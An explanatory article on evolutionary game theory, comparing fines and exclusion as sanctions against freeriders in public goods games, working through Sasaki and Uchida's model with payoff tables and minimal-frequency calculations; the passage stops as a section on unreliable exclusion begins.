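# Excluding freeriders compared with punishing them in public goods games

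## What do punishing and excluding do to a freerider?

A public goods game is a simple model of a joint venture. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool, the pool grows, and everyone takes an equal share. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money. Evolutionary game theorists use it to work out which behaviours spread in a population when people copy whoever does well. In both settings, the problem is freeriders, who pay nothing and still collect a share.

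Contributors can fine the freerider, usually at some expense to themselves, or exclude the freerider from the benefit. Under traffic law, for example, a driver who breaks the rules may have to pay a fine or may lose their licence. Theorists studied fines in detail long before they looked closely at exclusion. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, were the first to compare the two sanctions in one minimal model, and later work on exclusion builds on their version of the game.

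### The game without sanctions

Each of n players may pay an amount c into a pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all n players then share it equally. Players who pay are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors. The factor r is greater than 1, so contributions create wealth, but less than n, so a player who pays gets back less than c from their own contribution.

Sasaki and Uchida's figures use five players (n = 5), a multiplier of 3 (r = 3) and a contribution of 1 per player (c = 1). The group does best when all five contribute. The pool then grows from 5 to 15, and each player receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 0.

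When one of five players pays 1 into the pool, it becomes 3, but the payer gets back only a fifth of that, 0.6, and so loses 0.4. For a contribution c, multiplier r and group size n, this net cost is σ = c(1 − r/n), which is positive exactly when r is smaller than n. It is the same whatever the others do. Among four contributors, a fifth player earns 2 by paying and 2.4 by holding back. Among four defectors, the fifth earns −0.4 by paying and 0 by holding back. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but if all five defect, they earn nothing.

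### One group, two sanctions

A punisher contributes c like any cooperator, then pays a cost γ for each defector in the group and imposes a fine β on each of them. Nobody pockets the fine. An excluder also contributes c, then pays a cost e for each defector and shuts each one out with probability q. A defector who is shut out receives nothing, and the remaining members divide the whole pool among themselves. (Sasaki and Uchida write e and q as γ and β with bars on top.)

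Suppose a group contains one sanctioner, two cooperators and two defectors. Three players have contributed, so the pool is worth 9 and an equal share is 1.8. Before any sanction, the three contributors have 0.8 each and the two defectors have 1.8 each. Let the fine be β = 0.5, let both sanctions cost 0.03 per defector (γ = e = 0.03), and let exclusion always succeed (q = 1). Sasaki and Uchida use these values in their illustrations.

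| Payoff | No sanction | With one punisher | With one excluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sanctioner | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.94 |
| Each cooperator | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Each defector | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Whole group | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.94 |

The fine takes from each defector nearly seventeen times what the punisher pays to impose it. Yet the defectors still have the highest payoffs in the group, and the punisher now has the lowest. If one of the cooperators starts punishing too, each defector falls to 0.8, level with the remaining cooperator and still ahead of both punishers at 0.74. At this level of fine, the defectors fall behind only when all three contributors punish, which leaves each defector with 0.3.

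A single excluder is enough to reverse the ranking. With the defectors gone, three people divide a pool of 9 and get 3 each, or 2 after subtracting their contributions. The excluder also pays 0.06 for removing the two defectors. A second excluder would not help the group, because the defectors already get 0, but would pay another 0.06. In the model, every excluder bears the full cost for every defector, whatever the others do.

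The bottom row of the table explains most of the difference. Punishment removes 1.06 from the group through the two fines and the punisher's costs, and no one receives that money. Exclusion mostly transfers wealth. The 3.6 that the defectors would have taken goes to the three contributors, 1.2 to each, so the excluder spends 0.06 and gains 1.2. Sasaki and Uchida compare exclusion to volunteers who provide a pie and then ask those who did not help to go without, leaving bigger slices for the volunteers. They class it as a "self-serving" punishment, one that can pay the person who carries it out. The gain arises only because fewer people share the same amount.

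When exclusion sometimes fails, payoffs depend on how many defectors escape. Sasaki and Uchida give general payoff formulas for any q. With q = 0.5, both defectors escape in a quarter of cases, one escapes in half, and both are excluded in the remaining quarter. Before the excluder's costs, each contributor earns 0.8 if both escape, 1.25 if one escapes and four people share the pool, and 2 if both are excluded. On average, a cooperator earns about 1.33, the excluder about 1.27 and a defector about 1.01, so defectors still earn the least in this particular group. However, a defector who escapes while the other is excluded earns 2.25, more than either would have earned with no excluder present.

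### Who pays for the sanction

In both sanctioned groups, the cooperators finish 0.06 ahead of the sanctioner because they share in whatever the sanction achieves without paying for it. Game theorists call them second-order freeriders. *Why people punish defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) describes such players as cooperating in the main activity but cheating when the time comes to punish. They could gradually replace the sanctioners, leaving nothing to restrain the defectors. The ranking within one group doesn't settle whether this happens to excluders as readily as to punishers, because players' average payoffs over many groups can rank differently.

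The costs in the table are for peer sanctioning, in which individuals sanction defectors themselves and pay for each one they meet. In pool sanctioning, they pay a fixed fee in advance, whether or not there are any defectors. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compare pool punishment to paying towards a police force and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. They trace the pool design to a 1986 experiment by Yamagishi, which they identify as the first on public goods with punishment. Exclusion also has peer and pool forms. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, define a pool excluder as someone who pays a permanent cost to maintain an institution that keeps defectors from the benefit.

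Pool sanctioners pay a fixed fee even when everyone contributes. In a group of five contributors, peer sanctioners have nobody to sanction and earn the full 2, while pool punishers who pay the fee of 0.7 that Sigmund and colleagues used in their simulations would earn 1.3. But the fee makes it possible to see who supports sanctioning. Without it, nobody can tell a peer punisher from a cooperator who would never punish when everyone contributes. Pool sanctioners can identify second-order freeriders by their failure to pay the fee, and so can penalise them even when there are no defectors.

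### From one group to a population

Whether a behaviour spreads depends on its average payoff over all the groups that could form, not on its payoff in any one group. Sasaki and Uchida model a very large population from which groups of n players are drawn at random, so a sanctioner sometimes meets four defectors and sometimes none. The average payoff therefore depends on how common each strategy is.

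The standard tool for following such a population is the replicator equation. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write it as

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − ⟨π⟩),

where xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, ẋᵢ is the speed at which that share changes, πᵢ is the strategy's average payoff and ⟨π⟩ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than average grows, and one that earns less shrinks. Taylor and Jonker proposed the equation in 1978 and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983, according to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026). Biologists read it as a description of reproduction. For human groups the natural reading is imitation: people compare themselves with others and switch to a more successful behaviour, with a probability proportional to what they expect to gain.

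Suppose there are no sanctions, and half the population cooperates while half defects. With the numbers above, cooperators earn 0.8 on average and defectors 1.2, so the population average is 1. The cooperators' share then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 1), or −0.1. The gap between the two payoffs is 0.4 in any other mixture too, so the cooperators still decline. Defection is dominant here, meaning that it displaces the other strategy from every mixed starting point.

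Sanctions can change the outcome, because their effect depends on how many people use them. With only two strategies, the state of the population can be shown as a point on a line from all defectors on the left to all sanctioners on the right.

```
                         all defectors     all sanctioners
defectors dominate       ●──←──←──←──←──←──←──○
bistability              ●──←──←──○──→──→──→──●
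sanctioners dominate     ○──→──→──→──→──→──→──●
```

The arrows show the direction of change. The population settles at a filled circle and returns there after a small disturbance. It could in principle stay at an open circle, but even the slightest disturbance moves it away.

The middle line shows bistability, meaning that either strategy can take over, depending on the starting shares. The open circle inside the line marks the minimal frequency of sanctioners. If it sits at 40 per cent, sanctioners take over from any starting share above that and die out from any share below it. The starting points that lead to an end state are called its basin of attraction, so here the sanctioners' basin covers the right-hand 60 per cent of the line. Moving the open circle to the left enlarges that basin. Moving it all the way to the left-hand end produces the bottom line, where even a handful of sanctioners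 will spread through a population of defectors. Sasaki and Uchida found that punishers can reach the middle line at best, while excluders can reach the bottom one if excluding is reliable enough and reduces their own payoff little enough.

The equation describes only an infinitely large population without random effects. In it, a strategy whose share has fallen to zero cannot return, so someone has to try sanctioning, by mistake or as an experiment, before the equation can show whether it spreads.

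### Models of exclusion before 2013

Game theorists had modelled exclusion well before Sasaki and Uchida, but always combined with some other mechanism. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) studied a group that plays a similar game for a known number of rounds. Standard theory predicts that everyone in such a group will defect in the last round, since no punishment can follow. Cooperating in the next-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so everyone defects then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

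Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add a vote before each round in which any member can, at no cost, blackball any other, who then sits out the round. In their model, a larger group of cooperators produces more per head, so expelling someone who might cooperate later hurts everybody. But in the last round all will defect anyway, and a group of defectors earns the same at any size, so the members lose nothing by expelling an offender then. This makes the threat of expulsion believable one round earlier. In earlier rounds, when expulsion does hurt the group, members carry it out because anyone who fails to blackball an offender gets blackballed in turn. If members lose more from exclusion than they gain from cheating, and care enough about the future, cooperation can last until the final round. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects and nobody votes.

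They said little about fines, which they thought an unsurprising remedy because, in their account, a fine benefits the rest of the group, while expulsion deprives it of a useful member. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, however, fines enrich nobody, and the group loses no contributions by expelling defectors because they make none.

In *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis (2003) modelled ostracism that lowers the payoff of those who impose it. Within a single group, cooperators who never punished outcompeted the ostracisers, selfish members then displaced the cooperators, and the only stable outcome was an entirely selfish group. Cooperation survived in their simulations because there were twenty groups with people moving between them. The simulations started with only selfish agents and typically ended with roughly equal numbers of all three types.

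Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, relied on reputation instead. Group members first choose whether to contribute to a joint project, then take turns needing help. "Shunners" contribute to the project and refuse to help anyone who did not. Refusing saves them money, so the sanction costs them nothing, and those who help indiscriminately do worse. Shunners prevail against defectors only if they start above a minimum frequency; below it, defectors prevail. The mechanism also requires everyone to know everyone else's record.

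Each of these models supports cooperation, but none isolates the effect of exclusion or compares it with a fine under equal conditions. Sasaki and Uchida removed repeated rounds, reputations, family ties and competition between groups. Their players meet once, in random groups, and differ only in whether they contribute and how they treat those who do not.

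## Why can a few punishers not displace freeriders?

A lone punisher in a population of freeriders pays into the pool, gets only part of that money back, and then pays again to fine the others in the group. Those fines don't affect nearly all the other freeriders, who never meet a punisher. So the punisher earns less than the average freerider, and no one imitates it. As punishers become more common, more freeriders are fined, and eventually punishers earn more than freeriders.

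### The minimal frequency of punishers

Take a population that contains only punishers and defectors, and let z be the punishers' share. A player in a group of n has n − 1 co-players. On average (n − 1)z of them are punishers and (n − 1)(1 − z) are defectors. Punishers and defectors gain equally from what their co-players contribute, so that income drops out of the comparison. What remains is a defector's average bill for fines, β(n − 1)z, and a punisher's two expenses, the net cost of contributing σ and the average cost of fining, γ(n − 1)(1 − z). Punishers earn more than defectors when

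β(n − 1)z > σ + γ(n − 1)(1 − z).

Suppose first that almost everyone punishes, so z is close to 1. The cost of fining disappears, and the condition becomes β > σ/(n − 1). If the fine is smaller, punishers earn less than defectors whatever the share of punishers, and defectors dominate. In the running five-player example, σ is 0.4, so the fine has to exceed 0.1, or a tenth of the contribution. Such a small fine is enough because a defector among four punishers pays it four times.

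With a larger fine, the two sides of the condition are equal at exactly one share:

z* = (σ + (n − 1)γ) / ((n − 1)(β + γ)).

The contest is then bistable, and punishers can displace freeriders only if their frequency starts above z*. With Sasaki and Uchida's illustrative values, a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.03 per defector, z* is 0.52/2.12, or about 24.5 per cent of the population.

At that share, a player can expect 0.98 punishers among four co-players, so punishing starts to earn more than defecting roughly once each player meets one other punisher. For example, a player may have one punisher and three defectors as co-players. By defecting, this player would get 0.6 from the pool and pay a fine of 0.5, which leaves 0.10. By punishing, the player would get 1.2 from the larger pool, less 1 for the contribution and 0.09 for imposing three fines, which leaves 0.11. Punishing is slightly better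 for this player, even though the three defectors would then have 0.20 each. When groups form at random, which strategy grows depends on what a player would earn from each strategy with the same co-players, not on who earns more within a group.

### Why no fine is large enough

Raising the fine lowers the minimal frequency quickly at first. The table gives z* for the same five-player game at three costs of punishing.

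| Fine β | Punishing is free (γ = 0) | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 56.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 24.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 2% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.26% | 0.8% |

A larger fine lowers z* but never to zero, because β appears only in the denominator of the formula. The economic reason is that a lone punisher earns −σ − γ(n − 1) regardless of the fine. In the example, that is −0.4 for contributing and −0.12 for fining four defectors, or −0.52 in total. Defectors earn 0 on average, because almost none of them pay a fine. With a fine of 5, the four defectors in the punisher's group earn −4.4 each, far less than the punisher, but they are a negligible fraction of all defectors.

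More than three-quarters of the lone punisher's loss comes from contributing when nobody else does. Cheaper punishment helps, but the lone punisher is worse off than the freeriders even if punishing is free, which is why there is still a threshold in the column for free punishment.

If the multiplier stays at 3 and the group grows from five to 100 players, the minimal frequency of punishers for a fine of 0.5 falls from 24.5 to 7.5 per cent, because many more punishers fine each defector. But the lone punisher's loss rises from 0.52 to 3.94, because there are 99 defectors to fine. Sasaki and Uchida also simulated punishers who fine only one defector per group. This reduces the loss in the five-player game to 0.43, but it did not change their main results for punishment.

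The proof depends on an infinitely large population. In a population of 1,000, fining four defectors lowers the defectors' average payoff, and with the same payoffs a lone punisher does better than that average once the fine exceeds about 130 times the contribution. The punisher still loses money, and beats the average only because the four fined defectors lose far more.

This result also depends on people meeting only once. A fine in this game never changes what the fined person does next, so the punisher can never profit from it. *When Punishment Pays* simulated repeated play with defectors who responded to fines. Punishing and cooperating both grew from zero, and the population settled at about 94 per cent cooperating and 51 per cent punishing.

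### A misprint about excluders

An error in the caption to Sasaki and Uchida's graph of punishers against defectors could give readers the reverse of the article's main finding. The caption reads, in part, "the excluders cannot dominate the defectors for finitely large values of β", but "excluders" should be "punishers". The graph has no excluders, and β is the fine, which can be any size. The corresponding quantity for excluders is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so "finitely large" would make no sense. The caption to their graph of exclusion confirms that excluders can dominate. The same error appears in the main text, where a passage on punishment names the excluder as the defectors' rival.

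### Letting people stay out

Punishers who cannot invade a population of defectors may still be able to invade a population that replaces it. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) let players decline the game and live on a small fixed income. These nonparticipants neither pay into the pool nor take from it. Their income must be higher than what players earn in a group of defectors and lower than what they earn in a group of contributors. In the main example, these three incomes are 1, 0 and 2 respectively. Groups again have up to five players and the multiplier is 3, but the fine is 1 and each fine costs the punisher 0.3. If everyone had to take part, the formula above would put the minimal frequency at about 31 per cent.

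In a population of defectors, staying out of the game pays 1 instead of 0, so nonparticipants take over. The few people who still join then play in very small groups. Two contributors on their own split a pool of 6 and keep 2 each after their contributions, twice what nonparticipants earn. There is also no reason to freeride in a pair, because a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 paid in. Contributors therefore spread. As they do, groups fill up again, contributing becomes a net cost, and defectors return. Without punishers, the population repeats this cycle indefinitely. Hauert and colleagues calculated that it spends 48 per cent of its time with nonparticipants, 39 per cent with cooperators and 13 per cent with defectors.

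Punishers can take hold when almost nobody is taking part in the game. With no defectors to fine, they earn exactly as much as cooperators. In a population of 100, a single newcomer of either type has a 7 per cent chance of eventually replacing the nonparticipants. A single defector then has an 8 per cent chance of taking over a population of cooperators, but almost no chance of taking over a population of punishers. Punishers give way mainly to cooperators, who earn the same when nobody defects and can replace them only by luck, with a chance of 1 per cent. The population therefore keeps returning to a state in which everyone is a punisher, and rarely leaves it. It spends 72 per cent of its time there, against 14 per cent with cooperators, 9 per cent with nonparticipants and 5 per cent with defectors. When Hauert and colleagues made participation compulsory and kept everything else the same,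 defectors made up the population essentially all the time.

These figures assume a finite population in which newcomers are so rare that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Hauert and colleagues built on an earlier version of the argument that used infinite-population equations, but those equations gave no definite answer once the payoffs were made realistic. The remedy relies on chance to get the first few punishers established.

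More coercion can make the remedy less effective. If punishers fine nonparticipants as heavily as defectors, a lone punisher among nonparticipants has many people to fine. Its chance of taking over drops from 7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and punishers' share of the time falls from 72 to 40 per cent.

A more basic restriction on the argument is that people who stay out must go without the benefit. Someone who skips a hunt and then eats the meat is a freerider, and Hauert and colleagues give the preservation of the climate as a case in which nobody can opt out. Exclusion also works only if it is possible to keep people from the benefit, so where voluntary participation could help punishers get started, a group may well be able to exclude freeriders instead.

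Nonparticipants may also affect the public good they opted out of. Patients who pay for private treatment, for example, shorten the queue at the public hospital. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) added this effect to the model by letting each nonparticipant raise or lower the value of the pool by up to 1. With a safe income of 1 and no such effect, punishers prevail once the multiplier reaches 2. A multiplier of about 1.4 is enough if each nonparticipant adds 1 to the pool, but it has to exceed 3 if each subtracts 1.

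In the harmful case, using the numbers above, two contributors in a group with three nonparticipants share 3 instead of the usual 6. After subtracting their contributions, they have 0.5 each, which is less than the safe income. Contributors therefore have difficulty spreading, and at a multiplier of 3, nonparticipants prevail 85 per cent of the time and punishers only 13 per cent.

Helpful nonparticipants can hurt punishers even more. When Song and colleagues lowered the safe income to 0.5 and kept the multiplier at 3, punishers held the population 86 per cent of the time if nonparticipants had no effect on the pool. If each nonparticipant added 1, defectors held it all of the time. Two defectors in a group with three nonparticipants collect 1.5 each without anyone contributing, so they have no reason to leave. The cycle therefore stops at its first step, and punishers never get a chance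 to spread. In this case, punishers prevail only if the safe income is above roughly 0.6.

Another objection is that the original model allows only contributors to fine others and only defectors to be fined, although people in experiments sometimes fine contributors. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares three versions of the model. If contributors, defectors and nonparticipants can all fine and be fined in any combination, there are 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. If nonparticipants can neither fine nor be fined, nine strategies remain, and under strong selection cooperation is as common as in the original four-strategy model. I find the nine-strategy version more natural for a setting like a group hunt, where those who stay at home cannot see who did the work, but that is a judgement about the setting, not a mathematical result.

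### Punishing only in company

Punishers could also avoid most of the loss by punishing only when there are enough of them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model this in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. They object that most models have punishers act alone and automatically, citing ethnographic evidence that people usually punish collectively, after gossip has shown that others agree.

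In their model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, punishers give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If the number of others who signal reaches a threshold, the punishers contribute and fine those who do not. Otherwise, they freeride like everyone else. Fined freeriders generally contribute in later rounds, so punishers benefit from having punished, which they cannot do in Sasaki and Uchida's model because players meet only once.

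Boyd and colleagues also assume that the total cost of punishing a freerider falls as more people punish, because a target who is badly outnumbered can do little to hit back. If one punisher would pay 1, two pay a quarter each and three pay a ninth each, so the total falls to a half and then to a third. If the total stayed the same however many people shared it, punishers would have to be much more common before they could compete with freeriders.

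A punisher who is alone in a group now loses only the cost of the signal, which Boyd and colleagues set at one and a half times the cost of contributing for one round. If signalling cost much less, people would signal and then leave the punishing to others. When groups form at random and punishers are rare, nearly every punisher is the only one in the group and takes this small loss for no benefit. Punishers who wait for others to join them therefore still need to reach a minimum frequency before they can spread. They would not need to if the benefit of cooperation were so large that one person could recover the cost of fining the other 17, but Boyd and colleagues assume that it is not.

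If punishers start above the minimal frequency, they spread until they live alongside players who never punish. They don't take over completely, because players benefit from punishing only in groups with exactly as many punishers as the threshold requires. Their signals are wasted if the group has too few punishers, and any one of them could have left the punishing to the others if it has more than enough.

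The claim in the title that punishment can "proliferate when rare" depends on groups not being formed at random. Boyd and colleagues assume that group members are slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. Even if punishers are extremely rare in the population, a punisher then has on average about 1.2 other punishers among the 17 other members of its group. That is enough for rare punishers to spread if contributions are multiplied by 4 and each punisher waits for one, two or three others before punishing. If contributions are only doubled, rare punishers still cannot spread. Relatedness also lets them spread in larger groups, up to 72 members in the calculations, if cooperation brings a somewhat higher return.

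In the fully mixed population of Sasaki and Uchida's model, coordination reduces the first punishers' losses but does not prevent their failure. It also creates opportunities for people who punish for other reasons. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every possible combination of contributing and punishing. Coordinated punishment of freeriders emerged, but defectors could also coordinate to punish contributors, which could bring cooperation down again.

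## When do excluders displace freeriders, and how many are needed?

In the running example, a lone punisher among four freeriders ends up with −0.52, while a lone excluder who pays the same 0.03 per freerider ends up with 1.88 and the freeriders get nothing. Excluding can therefore spread from a single user if its cost is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, excluders need a minimum share of the population to start spreading, as punishers always do.

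The calculation is simplest when exclusion never fails (q = 1) and the population contains only excluders and defectors.

### What excluders and defectors earn

Suppose a group contains k ≥ 1 excluders. Together they pay kc into the pool, which grows to rkc. The defectors are excluded, so the excluders divide the pool and get rc each. After subtracting the contribution, each has c(r − 1), whatever k is. In the example this is 2, both for five excluders who share a pool of 15 and for one excluder who keeps a pool of 3. Each excluder also pays e for every defector in the group.

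A defector earns 0 in every group, because any excluder denies it a share and nobody contributes in a group without excluders.

Let z be the excluders' share of the population. Of an excluder's n − 1 co-players, (n − 1)(1 − z) are defectors on average, so an excluder's average payoff is

c(r − 1) − e(n − 1)(1 − z).

Defectors earn 0, so excluders become more common when this expression is positive and less common when it is negative.

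### When a single excluder is enough

Excluding costs most when the excluder is alone and has n − 1 defectors to remove. A lone excluder still makes a profit if c(r − 1) is greater than e(n − 1), which means that

e < (r − 1)c/(n − 1).

In the five-player example, the cost limit is 2/4, or 0.5 per defector. Below it, excluders dominate defectors, earning more however common they are, because each has fewer defectors to remove as the number of excluders grows. At a cost of 0.4, for instance, a lone excluder earns 0.4, and an excluder's payoff rises towards 2 as the defectors disappear.

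The limit is higher when the joint venture is more productive. It falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if contributions double, and rises to 0.75 if they quadruple. With a multiplier of 1.2, the limit for a lone excluder is 0.05 per defector.

Sasaki and Uchida derived the limit for an infinitely large population, but it also holds in a small one, because defectors with only one excluder among them earn 0 whether or not they meet that excluder. The finite-population model that Liu and colleagues published in 2017 has the same limit. In a finite population, a profitable excluder can still disappear by chance before anyone copies it. But when Sasaki and Uchida simulated 10,000 players with an exclusion cost of 0.03, initially rare excluders soon replaced the defectors, even when players switched to excluding at random only once in 100,000 updates.

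The limit on the exclusion cost is lower if finding out who is freeriding also reduces excluders' payoffs. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adds a fixed monitoring cost, which excluders bear even when there are no freeriders. A monitoring cost of 0.1 lowers the limit in the five-player game from 0.5 to 0.475. The paper sets the exclusion cost at 0.4, so a lone excluder still does better than the freeriders, with a payoff of 0.3.

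Two papers disagree on the minor question of what happens exactly at the limit. With free monitoring and a cost of 0.5, a lone excluder earns 0, the same as the defectors. The 2018 paper concludes that a population of defectors is then stable, while *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) concludes that it is unstable. The 2022 model has repeated rounds, but its formula reduces to Sasaki and Uchida's for a single round with free monitoring. The later paper is right, because once excluders make up a share z of the population, they earn 2z more than defectors and so spread. They spread very slowly at first, since their advantage is only 0.002 when they are one in a thousand.

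### Where the excluder's gain comes from

A lone contributor among four defectors loses 0.4, but gets a larger share of the pool with each defector who leaves. The table shows what happens when a lone excluder removes some or all of the four.

| Defectors removed | Share of the pool | Payoff if each removal costs 0.03 | Payoff if each removal costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
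| 1 | 0.75 | −0.28 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.06 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.41 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.88 | 0.40 |

Removing the first defector adds 0.15 to the excluder's share, and removing the last adds 1.50, which is most of the total gain. If each removal costs 0.4, an excluder who stops after two is worse off than one who removes nobody, and only an excluder who removes all four defectors makes a profit.

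This explains why excluders could no longer spread from a few users when Sasaki and Uchida let each excluder remove only one defector per group. Their formula for the number of defectors a lone excluder must remove gives at least three in the five-player game, which agrees with the table at a cost of 0.03. The formula counts the exclusion cost once, however many defectors the excluder removes, so it also gives three at a cost of 0.4. If every removal costs 0.4, as in their main model, the right number is four.

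The gain from excluding has to cover both the loss from contributing and the cost of excluding. Removing all four defectors adds 2.4 to the excluder's share, so someone who has already contributed benefits from removing them if each removal costs less than 0.6. But if each removal costs between 0.5 and 0.6, that person would have done better to defect.

Biologists had described sanctions of this kind before Sasaki and Uchida modelled exclusion. Cant and Johnstone (2006), in *Self-serving punishment and the evolution of cooperation*, argue that most punishment is worthwhile only if defectors respond to it by cooperating, but defectors have no reason to develop that response until punishers are common. A sanction avoids this problem if it benefits whoever imposes it, however the other party responds. Their main example is walking away. Reef fish, for instance, leave a cleaner fish that bites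 their flesh instead of eating their parasites, which immediately protects them from being bitten again.

Excluders make defectors leave and keep the pool, so they don't need to walk away themselves. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, exclusion changes defectors' later behaviour no more than a fine does, so excluders spread only because of their own earnings.

Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that a larger share is the only benefit of exclusion in their model, and call this a considerable limitation. They cite an experiment by Riedl, Rohde and Strobel in which exclusion worked even though it reduced the excluders' payoffs in the short term. The condition for a lone excluder to succeed therefore applies only to exclusion that spreads through immediate profit, and people may exclude for other reasons when it isn't met.

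### Can one person run the project alone?

The result for a lone excluder depends on the assumption that a contribution still triples once the four defectors are excluded and only one person remains. This is plausible for someone who plants a field and fences it off, but less so for a hunt or a building project that needs several people.

In the 2017 model by Liu and colleagues, a player who is the only one to join the game cannot run it and receives the nonparticipants' fixed income. But a lone excluder who has removed everyone else gets the full return of c(r − 1).

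Suppose instead that the pool grows only when it has at least two contributors, and that a single contributor just gets the money back. A lone excluder then loses the cost of excluding, so excluders again need a minimum starting share to spread. Recalculating the average payoffs with this change gives a minimum of about 1.5 per cent for an exclusion cost of 0.03 and about 22 per cent for a cost of 0.4. The minimum is still very low at the smaller cost because an excluder needs only an occasional partner.

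### How many excluders are needed when excluding is expensive

In Sasaki and Uchida's model, a lone excluder loses money if the cost per defector is above (r − 1)c/(n − 1). Excluders then displace defectors only if their share of the population starts above

z* = 1 − (r − 1)c/((n − 1)e).

For example, if removing each defector costs 0.8, an excluder gets 2 from the pool and ends up with 1.2 after removing one defector, 0.4 after two, −0.4 after three and −1.2 after four. Excluders break even when an average of 2.5 of their four co-players are defectors, which is the case when excluders make up 37.5 per cent of the population.

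The minimal frequency of excluders is about 17 per cent at a cost of 0.6, 50 per cent at a cost of 1 and 75 per cent at a cost of 2. It never reaches 100 per cent, because when nearly everyone is an excluder, there are few defectors to exclude, so each excluder earns almost 2 and the defectors earn 0. Costly exclusion can therefore protect a population of excluders even if it could not have established one. Punishment doesn't guarantee this, because defectors dominate punishers if the fine is too small.

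Exclusion is expensive partly because when several excluders remove the same defector, each of them pays. *Cooperation induced by random sequential exclusion* (2016) proposes having excluders act in random order, so that once one has removed a defector, the others don't pay for that defector. Every excluder pays a scheduling cost for this. The arrangement sustained cooperation under less favourable conditions than ordinary exclusion did, unless the scheduling cost was too high.

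If scheduling is free, sharing the work in this way lowers the minimal frequency of excluders from 37.5 to about 18 per cent at an exclusion cost of 0.8, according to a calculation with the five-player payoffs. One excluder is still enough only if the cost is below 0.5, because a lone excluder has nobody to share the work with. A scheduling cost would lower that limit.

### Excluders and punishers compared

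The next table compares the minimal frequencies for the two sanctions when removing a defector costs as much as fining one. The percentages are calculated from Sasaki and Uchida's formulas for the five-player game and are not figures they published.

| Cost per defector (γ = e) | Fine β | Minimal frequency of punishers | Minimal frequency of excluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 62.5% | none |
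| 0.4 | 5 | 9.3% | none |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 52.5% | 75% |

The top row uses the sanctioning costs and the fine from the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues. Adding the paper's monitoring cost of 0.1 raises the punishers' minimum share to 65.6 per cent, while excluders still need no minimum share.

When a sanction costs 0.4 per defector, punishers need a larger initial share of the population than excluders to displace freeriders, however large the fine. This is true even if punishers can fine for free and excluders still bear the cost of 0.4, because free punishment still requires a minimal share above zero. When both sanctions cost 0.8, punishers need a larger share than excluders if the fine is below 1.6 and a smaller share if it is above 1.6.

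This is because the two sanctions improve the sanctioner's position relative to the defectors by different amounts. Before any sanction, a contributor earns 0.4 less than a defector with the same co-players. Exclusion turns this deficit into a lead of 2, before the cost of excluding, so it is worth 2.4 whatever the mix of the population. Fines are worth as much as the average defector pays, which in groups of five is 4βz, where β is the fine and z is the punishers' share of the population. This is close to zero when punishers are rare, so exclusion is always the better sanction for the first few users. As punishers spread, fines overtake exclusion once the average defector pays more than 2.4. With a fine of 1.6, that happens when punishers exceed 37.5 per cent of the population.

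If sanctioning is expensive, punishers and excluders can each spread only once they make up a minimum share of the population, and with a heavy fine, punishers may need a smaller share than excluders. The fine at which both need the same share is 3.6 when sanctioning costs 0.6, 1.2 when it costs 1, and 0.8 when it costs 2. This fine stays above 0.6 however high the cost.

Fines large enough to give punishers a lower barrier than excluders also take more from defectors than the pool gives them. With a fine of 1.6 and 37.5 per cent punishers, the average defector receives 0.9 from the pool and pays 2.4 in fines. An excluded defector loses only the share of the pool. The model puts no limit on what defectors can pay, but a real group could collect such fines only from people with other money or property. If a group could take back no more than a freerider's share, its fines would be too small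 to give punishers the lower barrier.

The ranking can also change when punishers and excluders share a population. According to *Rationality alters the rank between peer punishment and social exclusion* (2018), punishment does better if it is efficient or if exclusion is expensive, but only when higher earnings make a behaviour slightly more likely to be copied. When people reliably copy whoever earns more, punishment cannot beat exclusion.

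## What keeps excluders from winning in every case?

A lone excluder does well in the running example because it ends up with the pool to itself. This works only if none of the four freeriders gets back in, if one person can exclude all of them, and if the pool is worth as much to one user as it was to five. Otherwise excluders may need a minimum share of the population before they can spread, as punishers do, and in extreme cases they can't survive.

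### Exclusion that sometimes fails

When exclusion can fail, Sasaki and Uchida assume that every excluder tries to remove every defector in the group, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. A defector who faces n excluders therefore escapes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

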